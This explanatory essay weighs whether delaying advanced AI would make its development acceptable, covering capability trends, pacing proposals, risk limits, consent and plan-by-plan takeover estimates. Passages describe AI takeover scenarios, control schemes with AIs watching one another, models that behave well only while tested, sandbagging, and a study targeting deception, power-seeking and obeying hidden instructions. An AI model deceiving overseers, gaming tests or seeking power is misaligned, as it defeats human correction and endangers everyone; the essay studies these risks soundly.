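# Would delaying advanced AI by a few years make its development acceptable?

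## What is being asked, and how fast AI is moving

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are trying to build it. Many people who think these companies are moving too fast would accept advanced AI if it arrived later. Suppose that AI far beyond the best human minds would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened. Would it be acceptable in 2033 or 2035 instead, and if so, what would have to happen in the extra years to make it acceptable? This became a practical question during 2026, when company heads, employees and legislators began asking for delays ranging from a few weeks to forever.

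### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at those tasks. "Advanced AI" covers both.

Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, and nobody knows how long it would last. In an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, assumes that AI beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work 1.5 years after the "automated coder". That is the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. The group says it is highly uncertain about the 1.5-year figure. If it is about right, a one-year delay during takeoff would lengthen takeoff by two thirds, while the same delay before takeoff would not lengthen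 it.

Delaying advanced AI involves a tradeoff between two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the chance that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe, for instance because humans permanently lose control to AI systems. Background risk is the chance of death or catastrophe from everything else, such as disease, old age, war and pandemics. Humanity faces the transition risk once, whenever the transition comes, but faces the background risk every year that it waits. A delay therefore has to reduce transition risk enough to outweigh the background risk faced while waiting.

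A delay is the extra time before someone builds or deploys a given capability, compared with what would otherwise have happened. A late date does not by itself imply a delay. One person may expect superintelligence in 2040 because the remaining research is hard, while another may want governments to hold it back until 2040 although companies could build it in 2030. Only the second scenario involves a delay and needs enforcement, because governments must restrain companies that know how to continue. Computing power and better algorithms may also accumulate in the meantime, so that capabilities jump when the restraint ends (this is usually called "overhang").

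There is also a case for delaying AI deliberately. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He thinks current models give them a great deal. If he is right, a year of waiting with capable systems available to study is worth more than a year of waiting for those systems to arrive. Someone can therefore oppose a ten-year delay while being comfortable with a forecast of 2040 and not wishing that the research were easier.

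### The present pace

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. Recent estimates have the horizon doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, so even a one-year delay looks large to people who trust the trend.

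The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The early rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours,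 though both are tenfold.

Critics worry more about the choice of tasks than about the statistics. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the exponential gains continue for some capabilities, but the models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR had the models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and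 mathematics but not in choosing a research direction.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam reports that real research work is messier than the benchmarks, and that the tasks AI can finish there are much shorter. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

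The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' summary, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up, as of October, to AI itself. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, and the gap between it and 1.9 suggests that personal productivity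 estimates are a poor measure of research progress.

Outsiders cannot check all of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that METR's published version is heavily redacted, including the analysis of what might limit further acceleration. He also concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up with one model family and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Epoch's index fits that reading fairly well. Its September 2026 figures put growth at the frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the pace from GPT-5 (150 points) to GPT-6 Astra (167 points, September 2026) was about 16 points a year. The doubling appears only with the models that Anthropic has kept in-house.

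Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's, because AI can double the speed of a laboratory's research while humans still decide what to work on. METR found that human researchers were in control of the process at Anthropic, but it also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Such autonomy matters to the question of delay because a takeoff begins in earnest only when AI can also choose what to work on.

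### When advanced AI might arrive

People close to the companies tend to give dates within a few years. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that one or two more years of the current scaling trend would probably yield what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. On Mowshowitz's reading of METR's report, a naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement, may be less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments step in.

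Forecasters further from AI development expect later dates. In late July 2026, the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median AGI arrival date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

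Differences in definition and timing each explain part of this spread. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a stricter test than most people mean by AGI. The Institute also ran its survey in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says moved many people towards earlier dates. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, well-informed people still disagree by around twenty years.

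Because of this gap between forecasts, people can disagree about whether a rule would delay anything. Suppose a rule says that nobody may build superintelligence before 2035. For someone who expects it in 2030, the rule gives five more years to prepare but postpones whatever good superintelligence would do by the same amount. Someone who expects it in 2047 would see no effect apart from the trouble of enforcing the rule. The AI Futures Project uses this point to appeal to sceptics. One of its proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group argues that anyone who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself should expect such a rule to change little, and so might as well accept it.

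### Who asks for how much

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Yoshua Bengio's. Few newer proposals give such a definite length of time.

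The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 names none. On its first day it carried 1,134 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and two of his co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means moderating when AI above a given capability is developed, without necessarily stopping its development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they want the mechanism ready for later use and do not ask for a change of speed now. An opinion column in Deseret News (2026) overstated the request by presenting it as a plea to slow down until humans can be sure of control.

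In September, Amodei went beyond the letter, writing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk replied with approval, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would slow it instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal's most concrete element, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. A regulator could extend the wait,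 and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

These measures fall somewhat short of the hope behind them. Four to six waits of that length would add up to one extra year, but only if companies did not use the time to advance their other work. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, which could delay development for much longer, but he gives no values for the thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of the legal proposals but still thinks the safety standard Anthropic is holding up to the industry is woefully inadequate.

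Other proposals tie the length of the delay to a condition. In an open letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws say they want the companies to agree on a pacing framework and keep to it until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. OpenAI published its own statement on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. Under either proposal, the delay could last a month or twenty years, depending on how the safety research goes.

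The longest delay proposed with specific dates comes from the AI Futures Project, which recommends that the United States and China agree to move superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group does not predict that this will happen. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios for its *First look* at the plan that the development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Other calls go further and set no end date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they do not expect to happen soon. More than 50,000 people had signed a softer statement from the Future of Life Institute by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported on it. The statement calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence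 can be built safely and the public supports it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded that the companies pause now, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants both a pause and a ban.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, sorts the objections to an outright pause into three: rivals could never coordinate on one, the benefits of AI are too great to forgo, and AI will not become powerful enough to need one. The last two are hard to reconcile, since AI would have to be enormously powerful to bring such great benefits. He also suspects that much of the disagreement over pacing comes from different ideas of "fast". The opponents want progress that is fast by historical standards. Most of the signers want that too, but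 fear progress many times faster. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today.

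## Three meanings of "acceptable"

People who agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be in 2030 and in 2033 can still disagree about whether developing it in 2033 is acceptable, because "acceptable" has three common meanings here. A timeline is acceptable by a comparative standard if it is better than the available alternatives. It is acceptable by an absolute standard if its risk is below a fixed limit. It is acceptable by a consent-based standard if its supporters can justify it to the people who bear the risk. The strictest version of this standard requires those people to have agreed to the timeline.

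Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, that a three-year delay would cut this to 20%, and that nobody can arrange a longer delay. The three-year delay is then the best option available, but its risk is ten times a 2% limit. Conversely, a plan with a 1% risk meets that limit but is a poor choice if another year of delay would do little harm and cut the risk to 0.1%. A plan could also meet the limit and be better than every alternative even though most people had voted against it.

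Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt his group's 2040 plan. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse. Someone with a fixed limit of 2% could accept all of his numbers and still reject the plan. They would then have to say what should happen instead, since by those numbers rejecting the plan leads to a higher risk.

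The available alternatives depend on who is choosing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his view that none of them can do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If one company held back, 2030 might be just as risky, with somebody else in charge. The American and Chinese governments, acting together, have more options. The same timeline can therefore be acceptable for Anthropic to pursue but unacceptable for governments to permit. Amodei can keep building models while asking for a law that would slow everyone down, without contradicting himself.

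AI companies also apply a comparative standard to individual models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how they often assess "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. But if each company compares its new model with the most dangerous one already on sale, every release can pass the test while the total risk keeps rising.

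### Fixed limits

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year may carry a yearly risk of up to three in a million. For British nuclear power, Ziosi and colleagues give two figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. British regulators treat the first as a ceiling and stop pressing for improvement at the second. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, so the British system applies a comparative test within an absolute limit.

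Russell derives a limit on AI risk from nuclear power. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony in which he put the figure closer to one in 100 million per year and described it as what the human race would accept as reasonable, which makes it partly a claim about consent.

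Russell has given inconsistent figures for how far AI exceeds the limit. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his figure as "a factor of 10 to 50 million". The later figure is closer to what Amodei's estimate implies, since a 25% chance of catastrophic harm is 25 million times the limit of one in 100 million. Both of Russell's figures compare a one-off risk with a yearly limit, but correcting this makes little difference to the conclusion. A 25% risk spread evenly over ten years is nearly 3% a year, still almost three million times the limit.

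Nobody can live with a risk limit of zero, because even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as the mathematician Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He then considers a limit of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a lot for a single product. He doesn't declare such a risk forbidden, because calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss are notoriously hard to trust.

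Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, accepts far more. He calls the highest extinction risk that a person would tolerate from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He accepts that risk because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it, so his fixed limit already involves comparing the risks of AI with the risks of going without it. Häggström says only that his own limit is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying the 2% to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

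The companies' own policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI's policy a score of zero on whether it expresses its risk tolerance in numbers. xAI specifies a level of harm, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but instead of a probability it refers only to a "non-trivial" risk.

A limit is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Aircraft engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts and a very long record of flights. Even so, they would need about three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in a billion hours. An event that can happen only once has no past record to work from. Häggström explains that tests of AI models also cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might behave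 well only while someone is testing it. He would put the burden of proof on the developers.

Russell draws the same conclusion and rejects the language of slowing down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares Amodei's proposal to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a rule that lets a company proceed only after it demonstrates that its system is safe, as with aeroplanes and medicines. Under such a rule, a delay of any length would not by itself make development acceptable. He thinks Amodei is in effect asking for the same kind of rule.

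### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests a much looser limit. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would require each company to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Three companies over the group's 18-month takeoff make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 54 is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a total risk of about 42%.

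The AI Futures Project based its 1% limit on what it thinks regulation could achieve, not on what people ought to tolerate. It estimates that regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China, and it would adjust the limit according to what China does. The limit is therefore relative. The group calls it enormously high next to the aviation standard, but also thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to meet.

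The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the three companies share the same flaws, so that they would all fail in the same month or not at all, the risk over 18 months is only about 17%. If the rule works as intended and stretches takeoff to three years, the same 1% a month adds up to 66%. Keeping the total at 40% would then require a monthly limit of about 0.47%. A monthly limit therefore favours companies that get through the dangerous period quickly, although the rule is meant to slow them down. A limit on the whole takeoff would avoid this, but assessors would have to forecast years of work instead of a month. Even monthly estimates would be new, because the risk report that METR has produced with the companies' cooperation contains no quantitative estimates.

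The choice of limit largely determines whether a few years of delay could be enough. The table starts from a 25% risk and assumes, purely for illustration, that it halves every year. It applies each limit to the whole transition, although Russell's is yearly.

| Limit | Expected deaths at the limit | Years of delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (Russell) | 80 | 25 |
| 1 in a million (Häggström's example) | 8,000 | 18 |
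| 2% (Aaronson) | 160 million | 4 |
| 42% (AI Futures Project, over 18 months) | 3.4 billion | 0 |

Someone who shares Aaronson's limit could reasonably want AI in 2034 instead of 2030. For someone who shares Russell's, a delay of a few years would not be enough unless safety improved in one large jump, for instance through a proof that a certain kind of system stays under control. Russell told Whitworth that a safe superintelligence is possible, but by a long and difficult technical path that the companies are not following. More time on their present path would therefore do little to meet his limit.

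### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Russell has said that governments are letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects this comparison and thinks a better one is a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and success would bring many more years of better health.

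The analogies differ most over the baseline. A person who declines to play Russian roulette stays healthy, while Bostrom's patient dies within months without the operation. Bostrom is right that humanity has no safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies carry risks too. But most people alive today have decades left, and humanity as a whole is not bound to die, as each of its members is. The surgery analogy therefore suits an 85-year-old much better than a 20-year-old. It also allows for delay, since a patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom includes this in his calculations, and under some of his assumptions a short wait is best.

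Surgery and ordinary Russian roulette both involve consent, since a patient agrees to the operation and a player points the gun at their own head. Russell's version of roulette deliberately removes that consent, which accounts for much of its force. Bostrom's comparison to surgery keeps it, although nobody has asked most of the people who would bear the risk of advanced AI.

The surgery comparison reflects the potential benefits of AI better than Russian roulette does. Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, which would be worth a great deal to nearly everyone. Russian roulette offers the people at risk nothing comparable. But a patient gets the whole benefit of their own operation, while who benefits from AI would depend on who owns it and who can afford the treatments. The companies' owners would also profit well before any cure arrived. A closer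 comparison would be a surgeon who operates on everyone in a town at once, including both dying and healthy residents, and earns a large fee if it works.

### The argument from consent

The objection that companies are gambling with other people's lives can be set out in steps:

1. Building advanced AI at the present pace carries a serious risk of killing or permanently disempowering everyone.
2. A few companies impose this risk, and the people who bear it have not agreed to it.
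3. Nobody may impose a serious risk of death on others without their agreement.
4. Therefore the companies may not go on until they have that agreement.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, and that Jacob Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic. Estimates from broader samples are lower. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also reports answers to a slightly differently worded question from the audience of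 an event at Harvard. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, but these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. The premise does not depend on the higher figures, because even a 5% chance of killing somebody is a serious risk by any ordinary measure.

As for the second premise, Häggström contrasts Altman with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Permission from elected governments is a weak defense of the companies while no government has won an election on the issue, and Russell calls that permission a dereliction of duty.

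In one well-known precedent, physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found it very unlikely, though they also called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 without anyone consulting the public. The atmosphere did not ignite, but that is little evidence of whether the physicists were entitled to take the chance.

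The third premise is too strong as it stands. If everyone must agree, each person has a veto, and no large project could ever go ahead. If fewer must agree, some people will bear a risk they refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call this informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Häggström's later reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

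One reply is that delay also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to it. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. Someone who dies in 2032 of a disease that AI would have cured in 2031 dies because of a decision that others made. A rule against causing deaths without the victims' agreement would therefore forbid governments from delaying AI as well as companies from building it.

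This reply defeats the strict version of the argument, but the 62 million figure overstates the harm of a year's delay. AI would save only some of those people, and only if the transition went well and the treatments reached them in time. Many people also see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them. That difference is less clear when a government forbids others to develop a cure, but medicine regulators do something similar whenever they hold back an untested drug, and most people accept this. Regulators can let dying patients try an experimental drug because the risk falls on those patients alone, whereas superintelligence would also put people at risk who were unwilling to accept it. A delay can also be reversed, while extinction can't. Voters who regret the delay can end it, although too late for those who have died in the meantime.

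That leaves a good case for collective consent, in which the people who bear the two risks decide whether to accept them. This requires enough time to inform people and hold a vote. Waiting alone does not produce consent. A few years might be plenty, but voters might refuse to consent.

It is hard to infer how people would vote from what they say in surveys about extinction risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may find it intolerable, while someone with a serious illness may put it much higher and still want to go ahead. Petitions count only those who choose to sign. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to a thousand, but this is his guess. A poll could test it by stating the risk and the possible benefit in the same question, and by asking how many years people would delay the benefit to reduce the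 risk.

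## How much risk falls with extra years

People answering such a poll would need to know how much risk each year of delay removes. One measure is the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which one more year of work reduces transition risk. If the risk starts at 40% and the rate is 20% a year, the risk falls to 32% after one year and to about 20% after three. Nobody has measured the rate, because the transition has not happened. There are only expert guesses, some experiments on current models, and arguments about which kinds of safety work take time.

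### What the time would be for

Progress in alignment research depends at least as much on having capable AI as on having more time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that ten years would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years, provided they were aligned and honest. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. If so, most of the value of a delay would come near its end, once these systems exist and people have good reason to trust them.

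Getting to that point is difficult because developers need aligned AI to help them work out how to align AI. Kokotajlo's group wants them to begin with control, in which independently trained AIs watch one another while teams of testers try to break the arrangement. Developers would then use better training and interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model) to build expert-level systems that are honest in practice, though not guaranteed to be honest in every situation. Vast numbers of those systems would do the remaining research.

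Some of this work takes calendar time no matter how many researchers there are. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to train. He thinks these delays will probably add up to more than a year.

Testing also stops and starts. Anthropic has described a procedure in which developers audit a model at several points during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. More staff can run more audits in parallel, but the rounds have to follow one another. Each round also needs a sufficiently capable model, because testing a weak model reveals little about how a much stronger one will behave.

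Extra rounds help less if a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Repeating the loop until the audits find nothing could favour models that hide their aims well. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about one narrow case, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

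Security matters because someone who steals a model may be less cautious than its developer. According to the AI Futures Project, China might obtain superhuman AI right after American companies build it, because their security is far from being able to keep out a determined government. Better security depends more on engineers, hardware and new working habits than on better AI. Extra years reduce the risk of theft only if defences improve faster than the models become worth stealing. The group thinks that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security might increase the American lead. Slowing down without that improvement would leave valuable models poorly guarded for longer.

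Laws and institutions depend most on calendar time. Kokotajlo points out that humans will still think at their usual speed when their AI assistants think 100 times faster, so he expects society to change at a pace somewhere between the two. Legislators have to pass a law, an agency has to hire auditors, and the auditors have to learn what to look for. A thousand more alignment researchers would not speed this up much. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a crude slowdown today with little preparation. The project would prefer a limit on the risk itself, but that requires competent outside assessors whom the government takes seriously, and they will take longer to find.

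*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* covers much of the same material but adds another way to lower the risk, which is for careful AI projects to succeed. A delay can make this less likely if only the careful projects slow down.

A year of delay also achieves little unless companies use it for safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should eventually have to devote at least 25% of their computing power to this research and publish the results. In its scenario of an unrestrained race, as little as 1% of resources goes to safety. If total computing power stays fixed, one year at 25% provides as much computing for safety as 25 years at 1%.

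### Estimates by plan

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimates linking risk to time. He compares several ways the United States could respond to advanced AI from early 2029, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his median figures. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. Plan C+ gains time through domestic regulation, and Plan B does so by sabotaging China's AI programme. Plan A is the verified agreement with China that postpones superintelligence to 2040.

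| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | about 1 year | 75% |
| C: spend some of the lead | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: sabotage | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

Lifland measures takeoff from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

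Taken at face value, five extra years of takeoff reduce the risk from 75% to 28%, or by about 18% a year. But time can't be the only cause. Takeoff is roughly five weeks longer in Plan C than in Plan D, and the risk is a fifth lower. Five weeks could hardly account for that drop alone, and the leading company in Plan C is also trying much harder. From Plan C to Plan A, the risk falls more slowly, by 14% a year.

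Even the 14% partly reflects things other than extra time. Plan A's takeoff is only six times as long as Plan D's, but it includes a million years of work by safety researchers, compared with 200 in Plan D. That means Plan A has, on average, more than 800 times as many safety researchers working at once. It also makes nearly all AI research public and assumes that governments can negotiate and enforce a difficult agreement.

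Suppose the reduction in risk depended only on the amount of research, and each doubling of researcher-years cut the risk by the same fraction. By Lifland's figures, that fraction would be about 8%. An extra year in Plan D with the same staff would double the research and lower the risk from 75% to 69%. If the reduction depended only on time, the same year would lower the risk to 62%. His figures are therefore compatible with a benefit of either 6 or 13 percentage points, and they don't show which is closer.

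The AI Futures Project's other example, in which regulation reduces the risk from 75% to around 40%, has the same problem. The group thinks the United States can slow down alone for at most a year or so before China catches up, but that delay would account for only part of the reduction. The regulation would also lower the risk without any delay, by pushing companies to choose safer designs, withdraw models that they catch misbehaving, and plan for a training run that turns out more capable than expected.

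The 40% is also well below Lifland's 55% for Plan C+, although both plans rely on domestic regulation. This is probably because the 40% assumes that assessors do their job well, whereas Lifland's medians cover good and bad versions of each plan. If so, competent government lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points, as much as the difference between Plan D and Plan C.

Lifland's colleagues disagree with him and with one another. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and a co-author of the 2040 plan, puts the risk of takeover at 45% under Plan D and about 20% under Plan C. By his estimates, a modest slowdown by a company that takes safety seriously would remove more than half of the risk. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90% under Plan D and about 70% under Plan C. The estimates for the two plans come from different parts of the project and rest on somewhat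 different assumptions, so the size of each reduction is only approximate. Even so, people who wrote the same plan differ greatly over how much a short delay would reduce the risk.

They agree more closely about Plan A, estimating its takeover risk at 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under that plan lower, at 15%, perhaps because an AI takeover could leave many people alive. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future, since a few people could still use AI to seize power for themselves.

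### Is safety work keeping up?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR found, safety research would need a similar boost to keep up. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, examines whether AI can provide one.

The researchers picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure:

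- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model on one chip for about half an hour, and saw its score before trying again. A separate program blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

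The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed three quarters of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed completely on one scored zero regardless of its other results. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, so the agents could not succeed by making it useless.

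By Anthropic's measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers had also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour.

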